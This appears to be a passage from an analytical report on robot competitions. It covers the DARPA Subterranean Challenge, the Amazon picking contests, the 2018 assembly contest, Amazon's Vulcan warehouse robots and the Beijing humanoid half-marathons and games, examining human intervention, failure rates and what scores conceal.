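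In interviews, the operators said they had intervened to save time, get robots through tight spaces and search promising areas first. One complained that robots got distracted by "nooks and crannies", as one would expect from software that gives every frontier the same reward. Other reasons had less to do with the robots. One operator had intervened more while in a bad mood after technical trouble, and "panic" about the remaining time also contributed. After watching the autonomous missions, the operators trusted the robots more and said they would intervene less.

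That trust may not transfer to other places. The team knew its test site well, and its robots found 82% of the objects there without an operator's guidance. With an operator, they had found 16 of 44 in the natural caves and 23 of 40 at Louisville. Those courses were less familiar and probably also harder.

### Whether the operator prevented damage

Robinson et al. counted two safety events in the missions with an operator and three in those without. With an operator, one robot tried to climb a steep ramp and another fell into a ditch. Without one, one robot snagged on some equipment, another fell over, and a third got tangled in temporary fencing.

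The researchers calculated a 34% lower rate of safety stops with an operator. However, there were only five stops, split two and three between the conditions, which is as even as five can be split. A safety observer with an emergency stop also followed every robot in both conditions, which limited how much damage could occur. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the operators prevented damage.

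The operators' accounts suggest that human intervention could help or do harm. One operator watched a Spot walk into a grassy area during mission 2 and said that moving it away might have prevented its fall. But on an earlier cave run, operators who distrusted the software took control and rolled robots over, damaging them.

In each of the two preliminary runs at Louisville, one of CSIRO's Spot robots lost contact and fell on the same railway tracks within about ten minutes. By the final run, the supervisor knew of the danger and, once the Spots were on the course, lowered the priority of the area leading to the tracks. Neither Spot fell there. This suggests that a supervisor can prevent a known failure by acting before losing contact with the robot.

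*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that moving obstacles blocked two of the team's four-legged robots during the final. Both robots kept trying to retrace their steps, and only the supervisor could cancel that command. One was within radio range, so the supervisor stopped it and sent it somewhere else. The other was out of range and stayed stuck for the rest of the hour, and the supervisor did not realise it was trapped. The first robot got free because the supervisor could reach it by radio, though better software could have freed both robots without a person.

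### Team MARBLE's final run

Biggie and colleagues published an unusually full record of their team's one-hour run, including every launch, intervention and report. The team used two Spot robots and two four-wheeled Husky robots. The supervisor took between 35 and 75 seconds to drive each robot onto the course, then let it explore. The team gives the average launch time as 41 seconds, but this matches its timeline only without the 37 seconds of driving before the clock started. The fourth robot entered just after the 11-minute mark.

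Almost 37 minutes into the run, the computer on one Husky failed. The team concluded that better protection from vibration would have made this less likely. Three minutes later, a Spot slipped on a slick rock in the cave section and fell. The sudden movement disrupted the software that estimated the robot's position, and a long, winding corridor that did not exist appeared on the team's map.

The team reports that these two failures reduced its use of the fleet from 92% to 73%. Four robots in a one-hour run have 240 robot-minutes available. The staggered launches used about 20 of these, so the team would have reached 92% without the failures. The failures took away another 43 robot-minutes, leaving 73%.

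The supervisor also made up for missed automatic detections, scoring five of the 18 objects (a rope, a survivor, two fire extinguishers and a helmet) by spotting them in the Spots' camera images. The supervisor saw four of these live and found the helmet in stored images during the last few minutes. Two robots later reported the survivor accurately, so the team would have scored that one anyway. The team had added the image feed, which sent about one compressed image per second, only after noticing at the event that it had bandwidth to spare.

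The supervisor corrected the robots' reported positions for two more objects. The supervisor also steered a Spot through fog for ten minutes, which led to six objects, and through a narrow cave passage for four minutes, which led to two. The team scored only seven of the 18 objects without any help from the supervisor after launch beyond approving a report.

Biggie and colleagues describe their robots as highly autonomous, and measured by time, they were. The supervisor's five interventions took 18 minutes, about a tenth of the robots' total working time. But the team depended heavily on the supervisor for its points. The share of time under manual control is a poor measure of autonomy if a person steps in mainly when it matters most.

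The supervisor was also a bottleneck. Information about three more objects reached the base, but the supervisor was too busy to notice it. One was a vent, which a robot reported about a metre from its true position with seven minutes left. The team scored none of the four vents on the course. Its detector had been trained on pictures of a vent with white side panels, which probably explains why it missed vents and mistook white walls for them.

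### What a team score can hide

All three leading teams lost the use of robots during the final, as their own accounts show.

| Team | Objects found | What happened to its four main ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| CERBERUS | 23 | One trapped out of contact; the four were operating for 31% to 69% of their time on the course |
| CSIRO Data61 | 23 | One fell after 22 minutes, one lost a track after 28, one fell after about 40 |
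| MARBLE | 18 | One computer failed after 37 minutes, one robot fell after 40 |

The figures for CERBERUS probably include time that robots spent waiting for instructions, so they do not measure breakdowns alone.

A failure may not affect a team's score, for several reasons. Another robot may find the same object. MARBLE's first Spot reported a backpack early in the run, but the team would have scored it anyway because both Huskies found it later. A failed robot's earlier discoveries also still count. MARBLE's supervisor earned a point by submitting a gas report from the broken Husky 16 minutes after its computer had failed. In CSIRO's run, the last working ground robot got close enough to a fallen Spot to re-establish contact, and the team's final point came through with 25 seconds left. The supervisor can also notice what the detectors missed.

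Suppose each of three robots has an independent 50% chance of finding a particular object. The team will find it with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If a supervisor then spots half of the objects that all three robots miss, the figure rises to about 94%. Someone who sees only the score can't tell this team from a single robot that finds 94% of the objects by itself.

Failures are often not independent, so sending more robots of the same kind would have added less protection than the calculation suggests. CSIRO's two Spots fell on the same tracks on consecutive days, and a CERBERUS robot shut down in its first preliminary run after catching a foot in a rail.

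This is still a legitimate way to design a rescue system, because the purpose is to find survivors and losing a robot matters much less than missing a person. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reports that DARPA's analysis of the final treated the loss of robots as inevitable in real deployments. The analysis also found that mixed teams did better, and that the human was often "the critical performance limiter".

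A mining company that wants to send one robot down a tunnel every day needs to know how often that robot gets stuck, how much a person has to help and who will retrieve it, and the score doesn't show this. A broken robot can also block others. When CSIRO's tracked robot came off its track, it blocked the only remaining route to a large cavern. The last tracked robot had to turn back and launch the drone it was carrying so that it was low enough to take a cave passage instead. The two teams with 23 points might look very different to the company, depending on the robots they lost and how much their supervisors did.

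### After the contest

After the final, underground robots were still some way from routine independent work. Kottege and colleagues wrote in 2023 that fully autonomous robots were not yet common in real field applications, especially in unknown and dangerous places. Parts of the technology were already commercial products, including Spot and the navigation software that CSIRO used on its drones and its partner Emesent sold, but sales are not a measure of how often a robot fails.

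Sriganesh and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon drew on their experience with Team Explorer, which came fourth, and kept a human operator in their new system. Explorer had needed helpers to remind its supervisor of tasks. In the new system, an operator can choose between driving a robot manually, using a joystick that avoids obstacles, setting waypoints and letting the robot explore on its own. Several operators can share the robots, but only one can command a given robot at a time. The screen offers only commands that are currently possible and shows which software components have failed, so the operator can restart them. The engineers argue that this design makes additional robots less of a burden. Robinson et al.'s method of repeating missions on the same course would be a good way to test this claim.

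In DARPA's later Triage Challenge, teams of ground and aerial robots search a mock disaster for casualties and also assess their injuries from a distance, as *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes. Each robot's sensors may miss something, so teams again combine several sources of information. Team Chiron used a Bayesian network, a model of how signs and injuries are related, to draw conclusions from incomplete data. It came fourth of 11 teams despite technical problems in its last run, according to *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025). As at Louisville, the overall ranking reveals little about the failure.

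*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes field tests with 20 casualties in which a correct report on severe bleeding earned four points within a "golden time window" and two points later. Any other result earned zero, so a system that wrongly reported no severe bleeding scored the same as one that reported nothing, although a medic who trusted the wrong report might pass by a person who was bleeding to death.

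## Picking and assembly contests, and what warehouse robots needed afterwards

DARPA's underground robots had one hour to find what they could, but a warehouse robot repeats one small job all day, so even a low failure rate soon produces many failures. Amazon held three contests between 2015 and 2017 in which robots had to take products from shelves or boxes without human control. It has since used robots for similar work in its own warehouses, and its engineers have published how often the robots fail.

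### Three picking contests

At the first contest, in Seattle in 2015, each robot had 20 minutes to pick 12 products from 12 shelf bins and put them in a plastic box called a tote. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the scoring. A correct item earned 10 points if it was alone in its bin, 15 if the bin held one other item and 20 if it held more, plus up to 3 points for awkward products. Dropping the item lost 3 points, damaging one lost 5 and removing a wrong one lost 12.

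Team RBO, from the Technical University of Berlin, won with 148 of a possible 190 points. MIT came second with 88, and the third team had 35. The 26 teams together picked 36 correct items out of the 312 on their lists, and half the teams scored nothing. The best robot worked at about 30 items an hour and failed on 16% of them, while a person doing a harder version of the job manages about 400 an hour with very few errors.

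Amazon changed the rules each year.

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 25, all known in advance | 39, all known in advance | Half known, half first shown 45 minutes before the run |
| Storage | Amazon shelf, lightly filled | Amazon shelf, more cluttered | Built by each team |
| Task | Pick 12 items | Pick 12 items; separately, stow 12 | Stow 16 items, then pick 10 |
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 15 minutes for each task | 30 minutes |
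| Winner | RBO: 10 right, 1 wrong | Team Delft: 9 picked, 11 stowed | Team ACRV: 9 picked, 14 stowed |

*Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average score of the ten best teams in the picking task rose by 38% in 2016, even though the bins were fuller. Stowing was easier than picking, because the robot could take whatever lay on top in the tote and push it into a bin without much care for what was already there.

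The 2017 rules made items harder for the robots to recognise but easier to reach. The winning team, ACRV from Australia, replaced the shelf with two open red boxes about the size and colour of Amazon's totes. Its robot, Cartman, could then reach straight down for every item and use the same recognition software throughout. The runner-up, from the University of Bonn, did much the same. The shelves in Amazon's warehouses open only at the front, so a robot cannot reach into them from above.

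### Late changes and tuning for points

Some of the failures in 2015 had little to do with picking. Correll and colleagues mention teams that failed because they changed their software at the last minute, and others whose grippers could not get past the lip of the shelf. One team taped an umbrella to its robot to block the lights in the hall. Team A.R. looked very promising in the warm-ups but picked only one item. To reach a glue bottle in the bottom left bin, its robot turned in a way that wound the vacuum hose around the arm, which had never happened in testing.

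Even the same product could come in different packaging. Some rubber ducks came in a plastic bag and others did not, which greatly affected the robots' vision. The organisers let each team choose which version to use, but a warehouse has to handle whatever the manufacturer sends.

Teams also designed for the scoring rules. Most chose the order of their picks to maximise expected points, which would make little sense in a warehouse, where someone must eventually pick every item. In 2016, the best robots apart from Delft's first moved a board into place as a ramp so that dropped items would slide into the tote. Delft's team trained its recognition software on about 20,000 images of the 39 products, plus 500 labelled images of them in the shelf and tote, and detection became almost flawless. That preparation would be of little use in a warehouse that stocks more than a million different products.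 Amazon made it much less effective in 2017 by withholding half of the products. *Design of a Multi-Modal End-Effector and Grasping System* (2017) adds that teams got bonus points for handling the new ones.

### Suction, contact and second attempts

Suction was the clearest success of the first contest. Of the 25 teams that answered a survey, eight of the nine that used suction scored points, compared with five of the other sixteen. A suction cup needs only one patch of surface, while fingers have to press on an object from opposite sides. Several teams used ordinary vacuum cleaners, which keep pulling air even when the seal is poor. This mechanical explanation is convincing, though better teams may also have been more likely to choose suction. Half of the teams that didn't use suction said they would add it.

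The products also suited suction, with only two of the 25, a wire-mesh pencil holder and a set of foam balls, hard to pick up that way. The Bonn team reports in *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (Schwarz, Lenz and colleagues, 2018) that it could handle every item by suction in 2016, although some needed special movements. It added a finger for 2017 in case the unknown items needed gripping.

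The winners of the first two contests, RBO and Delft, handled contact differently. RBO's robot moved until its sensors detected contact and then reacted, without planning collision-free paths. Delft's robot planned every movement in advance and treated contact with anything but the target as a collision to avoid. It rejected many reachable items for lack of a clear path, and Hernandez and colleagues concluded that handling objects requires contact with the surroundings. Amazon's engineers later built their stowing robot around the same idea.

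By 2017, the most successful robots were those that detected their own mistakes. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow et al., 2017) uses video and score sheets to compare the eight finalists. The robot with the best grasping rate succeeded in 79% of its attempts and came fourth. Another succeeded in 78%, but half of the items it moved incurred penalties, and it came seventh. The winning robot, also called Cartman, succeeded in 63%. It kept three possible grasp points for each item and tried the next if the first failed. Scales under the boxes measured the weight of each lifted item, and if the weight didn't match the item Cartman had identified, the robot could show the item to a second camera.

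The same team had come sixth in picking and fourteenth in stowing the year before. It then built a completely different robot and spent as much time as possible testing the whole system on simulated contest tasks, including situations contrived to make it fail. The team credits this testing for its win. The results support that, although the new robot may also have contributed.

Morrison and colleagues then ran their robot, Cartman, for a whole day, which few contestants do. In 7.2 hours, it made 863 grasp attempts, of which 622 succeeded. It recovered by itself from all but ten of the 241 failures. People had to step in for those ten and once more to reset a slipped drive belt, an average of one intervention every 39 minutes. If these problems occurred at a constant rate, a 27-minute run like the one that won the final would have an even chance of needing no intervention. The team chose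 the 17 test items and left out the mesh cup, which Cartman could not grasp when the cup lay on its side. The quoted speed of about 120 picks an hour includes failed attempts, and Cartman made about 86 successful grasps an hour.

### Assembling a belt drive

The assembly contest at the 2018 World Robot Summit demanded more precision. Sixteen teams had to sort parts into trays, fit 14 parts to a board, assemble a belt drive unit, and then build a version of the unit with parts they had first seen in detail a day earlier. Some parts fitted so tightly that even people could jam them. *Robots Assembling Machines* (von Drigalski, Schlette and colleagues, 2019), written by members of six of the teams, reports that no team completed any of the four tasks in full.

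Only one team, FA.COM, finished the standard belt drive during the contest. It took 50 minutes and seven restarts, because of a dropped screw and trouble with the pulley and belt. An unskilled person needs six to eight minutes. The next day, at an exhibition, the same robot finished in under 20 minutes. Von Drigalski and colleagues call this a testament to how repeatable robots are once the process is set up, but a single faster run is weak evidence of repeatability.

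FA.COM built a conventional factory cell, in which fixtures hold parts in exact positions, and estimated the work at six person-months. Other teams relied on cameras, force sensors and flexible grippers to cope with parts that were slightly out of place. The winner, SDU Robotics from Denmark, combined the two approaches and spent about 80 person-months on the work. It brought 3D printers to make new gripper fingers for the surprise parts. Fixtures caused long delays when a team switched tasks, and poor lighting and calibration errors caused problems for sensor-based systems.

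In a survey that nine teams answered, SDU Robotics, O2AS and Robotic Materials all said that such systems were still far from the robustness and repeatability that industry needs. O2AS and BerlinAUTs said the systems lacked robustness and the ability to handle errors and recover from them without help. A factory robot that drops a screw has to notice, find it or fetch another, and work out which steps to repeat, whereas in the contest a person could restart the subtask. SDU Robotics suggested holding the contest again with the same tasks to measure progress, which would have been more informative than setting new ones.

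### Amazon's stowing robot

Amazon unveiled Vulcan, a pair of robot systems, in May 2025. They stow items in and pick them from tall fabric shelves divided into small bins, with elastic bands across the front to keep the items in. Mobile robots carry the shelves to workstations. Amazon's staff put items into such bins more than 14 billion times a year.

In the stowing system described in *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a person takes items out of a tote, checks them and feeds them to three robot workcells. Each workcell holds up to 32 items in a buffer. When a shelf arrives, cameras view the bins through the bands across them, and software estimates how much room the robot could make in each bin. The software then chooses a combination of item, bin and movement that is likely to succeed. One device hooks the bands aside. The main arm pushes the existing contents aside with a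 thin metal plank and feeds in the new item from between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts. If there is too little room, the arm keeps hold of the item and returns it to the buffer.

The team reports more than 500,000 stows in a working warehouse. Human observers checked the outcomes of the most recent 100,000 attempts.

| Outcome | Share of attempts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 85.9% | Nothing |
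| Not stowed, but still in the gripper | 9.3% | The robot returns the item for another try |
| An item fell on the floor | 3.8% | A person has to deal with it |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% | It may cause trouble when the shelf moves |
| Damage | 0.2% | A person has to deal with it |

This is unusually good evidence because the sample is large, it comes from routine work, and the engineers counted failures that a video would not show. However, the company is reporting on its own robot.

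Most failures had physical causes familiar from the contests. The robot succeeded 91% of the time when it could put an item straight into free space, but only 67% of the time when it first had to push things aside. On 4.8% of stows, the bands were not fully out of the way, and a band could fling the item back out. A soft toy in a plastic bag bent over the edge of a bin and slid to the floor because the force sensors could not detect that it was going in wrongly. Books accounted for much of the damage because their pages caught on neighbouring items and folded back.

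Vulcan was about as fast as a person. In March 2025, it averaged 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. Inbound Logistics' *Enter* reported that it had become slightly faster than the average person. In a separate test, software trained to predict which stows would succeed raised the robot's rate by about 7%, which would bring it to roughly 240 an hour.

### Picking, and when a person takes over

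Picking from the same bins has proved harder. *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports figures from an Amazon research paper. From January to March 2025, Vulcan's picking stations received 6,561 requests that software had already selected as suitable for a robot. The robot tried to extract the item in 5,157 cases and succeeded in 4,690.

The system succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts but 71.5% of all requests. A company could truthfully advertise either percentage, so a warehouse manager would need to know both. Most of the difference comes from the 19.4% of requests that the system passed to people before the arm attempted a pick, because it could not deal with the bands or find a safe way to pick the item. For example, the software might not recognise the target, or might find another item in front of it.

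When planning fails, the system releases the shelf and sends the request to a human workstation, and a mobile robot carries the shelf there. The customer still gets the order, but the extra trip can add to congestion on the warehouse floor, so the researchers want to screen out unsuitable requests earlier.

An older Amazon robot, Robin, lifts sealed packages from a conveyor belt, which is easier than picking loose products from a bin. In a production test published in 2023, it succeeded in 92.28% of attempts with the best hand-written rules and 93.73% with a model trained on past picks. Robin made about 1.16 million attempts with each method, enough to show that the small difference is real, which no contest could have done. All these rates are lower than Epoch AI's estimate of more than 99% for warehouse picking robots, perhaps because other companies count retries as successes or handle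 easier items.

### What a failure costs

A robot that makes 1,000 picks a day will fail 100 times a day at a 90% success rate, 10 times at 99%, and once at 99.9%. How much staff time this takes depends on what a person has to do about each failure. The table is based on an assumed three minutes per failure if the person has to walk over, clear the problem and restart the robot, and 15 seconds if they have to pick an item that arrives at a nearby workstation.

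| Success rate | Failures a day | Staff time at 3 minutes each | Staff time at 15 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 5 hours | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 10 | 30 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 | 3 minutes | 15 seconds |

At 400 picks an hour, a person could do all 1,000 picks by hand in two and a half hours. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time would take up twice as much staff time if each failure took three minutes to deal with, but would save more than two hours a day if each took 15 seconds. The robot saves labour only if each failure takes less than 90 seconds to deal with at a 90% success rate, or less than 15 minutes at 99%.

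*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains that a robot can retry a failed pick if the item stays undamaged in the tote. A dropped item may need a person or get in the way of other robots, and picking up two items at once causes errors further down the line. An overall success rate would not show which kinds of failure a new method had reduced. In a week-long test with about 17,000 attempts, the researchers estimated that their method could cut wrong picks by 38% and dropped items by 41%, but double picks by only 2%.

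A similar calculation works for Amazon's stowing robot. At 243 items an hour, a person takes about 15 seconds to stow one. The robot still uses about five seconds of staff time per item, because one person feeds three workcells, so it saves nine or ten seconds. It drops or damages an item about once in every 21 successful stows, so it saves labour only if each accident takes less than about 200 seconds to clear up. This estimate leaves out maintenance, which would reduce the saving, and people's own mistakes, which would increase it. But it helps explain why Hudson and colleagues want a disproportionate focus on reducing defects before the system expands much further. They accept failed attempts in which the robot keeps hold of the item, although they hope to reduce these from 9% to about 3%.

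### Why Amazon could use robots that often fail

Vulcan's success rates would be worryingly low for a robot that worked alone, but Amazon could deploy it because its engineers controlled almost everything around it. The shelf comes to the robot and stops in a known place. The stowing system also divides the job among several specialised machines, where a contest team would typically have used one or two arms. Because these machines work at the same time, the robot keeps up with people, even though people are still faster at rearranging the bins.

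The robot's task is also restricted, because people remove liquids and damaged goods before they reach it. Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item the company stocks, and works mainly on the top rows, about eight feet up, and those just above the floor, where people would otherwise need a stepladder or have to crouch. Hudson and colleagues estimate that leaving the top rows to robots would make human stowers 4.5% faster overall, so the robot can be useful even if it does only some of the stowing.

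A contest robot has to attempt the items on its list or lose the points, whereas the stowing robot can choose among 32 items and up to 52 bins and leave difficult combinations for later or for a person. Its 85.9% success rate applies only to stows that its software selected as promising. The robot would probably do much worse with a random item and a random bin.

In Amazon's 2017 stowing task, robots had to pick items out of a cluttered tote, but in the deployed stowing system a person does this, partly because a person can spot an opened box or an expired product at the same time. Hudson and colleagues credit the contests with exploring the problem but list several difficulties the contests left out. A warehouse has millions of products instead of dozens, often with only approximate records of their size and weight, and every item has to stay visible and within reach for whoever picks it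 next.

Correll and colleagues had predicted in 2016 that existing or near-future technology could automate this kind of work. They were right, but it took time. Ten years after the first contest, Amazon was expanding its Vulcan trial in Spokane, Washington, from six robots to 30 (Leonida, 2025, *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment*). By October 2026, Amazon had more than a million robots, but most of them moved shelves and other loads. According to 虎嗅网, only a few thousand were arms that handled products or packages directly. Amazon expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

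Not every robot that Amazon announces stays in use. In October 2025, the company presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). Four months later, it added a note to the announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology.

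## The Beijing humanoid races and games of 2025 and 2026

Amazon's engineers controlled almost everything around their robots, so the company could use robots that often failed. Humanoid robots in Beijing have competed in less controlled surroundings. Since 2025 they have run a half-marathon through the city's streets, and at the World Humanoid Robot Games they have sprinted, fought, made beds and put out fires. In a year, the fastest went from jogging slowly to beating human records, but at simulated work the robots were still slow and often failed.

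Most of the detail about these events comes from organisations with an interest in their success. City officials help run the events. Xinhua, Global Times, China Daily, Beijing Review and the broadcasters CGTN and CCTV are all state media, and the business outlet Yicai Global belongs to a state-owned group. Associated Press and Reuters are independent, but they also relied on the organisers for figures such as race times and the number of entrants. The state outlets did, however, report failures and quote critics.

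### The half-marathon, from six finishers to 47

The first race took place on 19 April 2025 in Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the south-east of the city. The robots started one minute apart, and barriers separated them from the human runners. Tiangong Ultra, a 1.8-metre-tall robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won in 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. It fell once, and its operators changed its batteries three times, according to Smithsonian magazine. People guided most of the robots. The winner tracked a target by ultra-wideband radio, a short-range signal, so it did not navigate by its own sensors alone.

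Organisers advised teams to use one robot and one set of batteries, but the rules let them change batteries and bring in backup robots, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Insider Details of Humanoid Robot Marathon Regulations Unveiled* (2025). Global Times described supply stations along the track where teams could do so. One widely shared video showed a G1, a robot made by Unitree, collapsing at the start. Unitree replied that the company itself had not taken part in the race, according to TechNode (2025).

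A year later the race was about five times as large. The Global Times article *Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026) gives the number of finishers, based on official data.

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 or 21 | 102 |
| Finishers | 6 | 47 (18 autonomous, 29 remote-controlled) |
| Share that finished | About 30% | 46% |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
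| Winner's average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |
| Known help for the winner | Three battery changes, a radio target | People lifted it after a crash near the finish |

The 2026 winner was Lightning, a robot from the smartphone maker Honor, which beat the human record of 57:20. The winning time fell by 69% from 2025, but this reflects the best robot's performance much more than the field's, because more than half of the teams still failed to finish.

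News reports also said that about 40% of the robots were autonomous. This figure refers to entrants, not finishers. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026) had already put autonomous teams at 38% of the field in March, nearly four weeks before the race. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reported that about 40% "navigated the course autonomously", which could suggest that they all finished. By coincidence, 18 of 47 finishers is also 38%.

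If 38% of the 102 teams ran autonomously, that is about 39 teams, and 18 of them finished. About 63 teams used remote control, and 29 of those finished. About 46% of each group therefore finished, but only 18% of all teams did so autonomously. Autonomy doesn't seem to have made finishing less likely, although stronger teams may have been more willing to try it.

### What help the 2026 runners had

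Organisers tightened the rules after the first race. The E-Town official Liang Liang said that higher penalties for changing batteries or replacing robots would discourage quick fixes during the race (Yang, 2025). Remote operators had to stay in their vehicles unless getting out was absolutely necessary. People could intervene with autonomous robots in only four kinds of situation (Li, 2026).

However, teams could learn the course before the race. Each had a personal assistant whose services included mapping it (Beijing Municipal Government, 2025), and more than 70 teams took part in a full rehearsal a week before the race (Beijing Municipal Government, *Race to Start This Weekend!*, 2026). The course still had difficult features, including slopes of up to 8%, more than ten types of terrain, a traffic island and 22 turns, some nearly right angles (Zhou, *Humanoid robots shatter human record,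 showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon*, 2026). A good map would give a robot the location of all of these.

The champion also needed help from people, who got it back up after it crashed into a railing metres from the finish, according to *Humanoid robots race past humans in Beijing half marathon showing rapid advances* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard. Zhou's article for Xinhua mentions an Honor robot hitting the barrier, but not that the champion crashed or that anyone lifted it. The robot may well have navigated the whole way by itself, but lifting it was an intervention, so the run was not strictly fully autonomous.

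### How the penalty for remote control decided the race

The champion, an autonomous Honor robot, finished in 50:26. Another Honor robot, remote-controlled by an operator following in a golf cart, crossed the line first in 48:19. The rules multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its official time to about 57:59. It would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to win.

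The choice of 1.2 made little difference to the top places, since any multiplier above about 1.04 would have produced the same champion. The next two robots, also autonomous and from Honor, took about 51 and 53 minutes, so any multiplier above about 1.10 would have kept the remote-controlled robot out of the top three.

The first two robots to finish the Beijing half-marathon were the same Honor model, so their times are worth comparing. Jones (2026), in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, calls them Shandian and Lightning, although *shandian* is Chinese for "lightning". The autonomous robot took only 4% longer than the other, even with a crash, so steering was probably not what limited these robots on a fenced and mapped course. This is a single comparison between two teams, so the true effect of autonomy on finishing time could be larger or smaller.

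For a team that wants to place well, the rule makes autonomy worthwhile if it adds less than 20% to the robot's time. The penalty grows with the robot's time, from ten minutes for a 50-minute run to 36 minutes for a three-hour run. The rule gives no reason to choose autonomy to a team whose main worry is that an autonomous robot might not finish.

The official time also combines how fast the robot ran with who was steering, which a buyer would want to know separately. The time of 57:59, for example, is an adjusted figure, and no robot ran the course that fast. The two categories are also coarse. A remote-controlled robot that needed one correction would get the same penalty as one that a person steered throughout. A robot that relied less on the map would gain nothing in the ranking, much like MIT's car at the Urban Challenge. Publishing each robot's unadjusted time with a list of interventions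 and battery changes would solve most of these problems.

The World Humanoid Robot Games penalized remote control much more heavily in their work events. Fully autonomous robots kept all their points, while remote-controlled robots kept half, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026). A remote-controlled robot that earned every available point would only tie with an autonomous robot that earned half of them. This gives engineers a strong reason to work on autonomy, but the winner may be a robot that did less of the job. A company willing to pay for remote operators would need the unadjusted scores.

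### Records at the World Humanoid Robot Games

The games began in August 2025 with 280 teams, more than 500 robots and 26 events. The August 2026 games had 666 teams, 2,056 robots and 51 events. The number of robots quadrupled, while the number of teams rose by a factor of 2.4. Xinhua mistakenly reported that the number of teams had quadrupled.

*Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) compares the best results from the two years. The human records are for the flat races.

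| Event | 2025 | 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26 |
| Standing long jump | 1.25 m | 4.83 m | |
| Standing high jump | 0.96 m | 3.40 m | |

Beijing Review's *Autonomous athletes* (2026) compares the high jump with the human record of 2.45 metres, but people set that record with a run-up.

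All five robots in the sprint final ran faster than Usain Bolt's record, as they had in the semi-finals the day before. These ten runs, over two days and in front of spectators, show that the result was not a fluke and are much better evidence than one filmed run.

It is harder to tell whether a person was steering. Xinhua wrote that all the track events required full autonomy "except for the 100-meter and 400-meter hurdles", which could exempt the flat 100 metres or only the 100-metre hurdles. Beijing Review reports that Tiangong Ultra's developers had replaced software that followed the lane lines with software that located the robot on a map, so the winner probably steered itself.

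### Falls and crashes

Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026) reports that some robots collapsed at the starting pistol, others twitched while clearing obstacles, and several could not brake after the finish and hit the safety wall. Tang Jian, chief technology officer of the centre that built Tiangong Ultra, said that a robot's movement is extremely hard to control at very high speed and that imperfect control can throw it off balance on a bend. He gave current humanoids 60 points out of 100 and said the other 40 depended on stable control over long periods.

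The scoring helps explain the crashes into the wall. A sprint ends at the line, so a team loses nothing if its robot can't stop afterwards. Stopping also gets much harder with speed. The 2026 winner was about two and a half times as fast as the 2025 winner, so a robot of the same weight would have about six times as much kinetic energy to lose. A robot that can't stop is dangerous to people nearby, whatever its speed.

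The winner of the 400-metre obstacle race took 4 minutes and 11 seconds, more than six times as long as the winner of the flat 400 metres. Li Delong, an engineer at Unitree, blamed failures on the obstacle course mainly on poor balance, badly sequenced movements and a lack of coordination between parts of the body. In the 4×100-metre relay, only one team completed its race and reached the final. A member of that team said the exchange was difficult because the track was 2.1 metres wide, and large robots could easily collide if they followed fixed paths at speed.

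Unlike the two-legged robots that fell in 2015, many of these robots could get up again. Guo Yijie, who leads humanoid development at the Beijing centre, said that falling is normal in competition and that the robots are trained to recover. *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes fighting robots that got up with broken arms and legs and carried on. Some then struggled to find their opponents and wandered out of the arena. To recover fully from a fall, a robot also has to work out where it is and what it was doing.

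### Half an hour at a fire station

The firefighting final took place on 16 August 2026, before the games officially opened. Organisers had moved the event from a model room to a real fire station in Beijing and entered 23 teams. Each robot had 30 minutes for three tasks:

1. Find two simulated hazardous substances, placed at random, and send back images so that it could report their types to the judges.
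2. Find three open valves of different types, chosen at random, and close them.
3. Identify the source of a fire, find an extinguisher and spray until the fire was out.

Human firefighters lit the fire and watched how the robots used the extinguisher. Three of the twelve teams that ran that day finished, but twelve runs are too few to estimate the underlying success rate precisely.

The three tasks contain about eight steps, counting each substance and valve separately and splitting the last task into three. If the steps had equal and independent chances of success, a robot would need only an 84% success rate per step to finish a quarter of its runs.

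Outdoor conditions made the steps harder, as rain and changing light affected how well the robots recognised and handled objects. Yang Liqi of UniX AI told Sun that real situations often differed from those the team simulated in its laboratory, and that this was one reason several teams could not complete their runs that morning.

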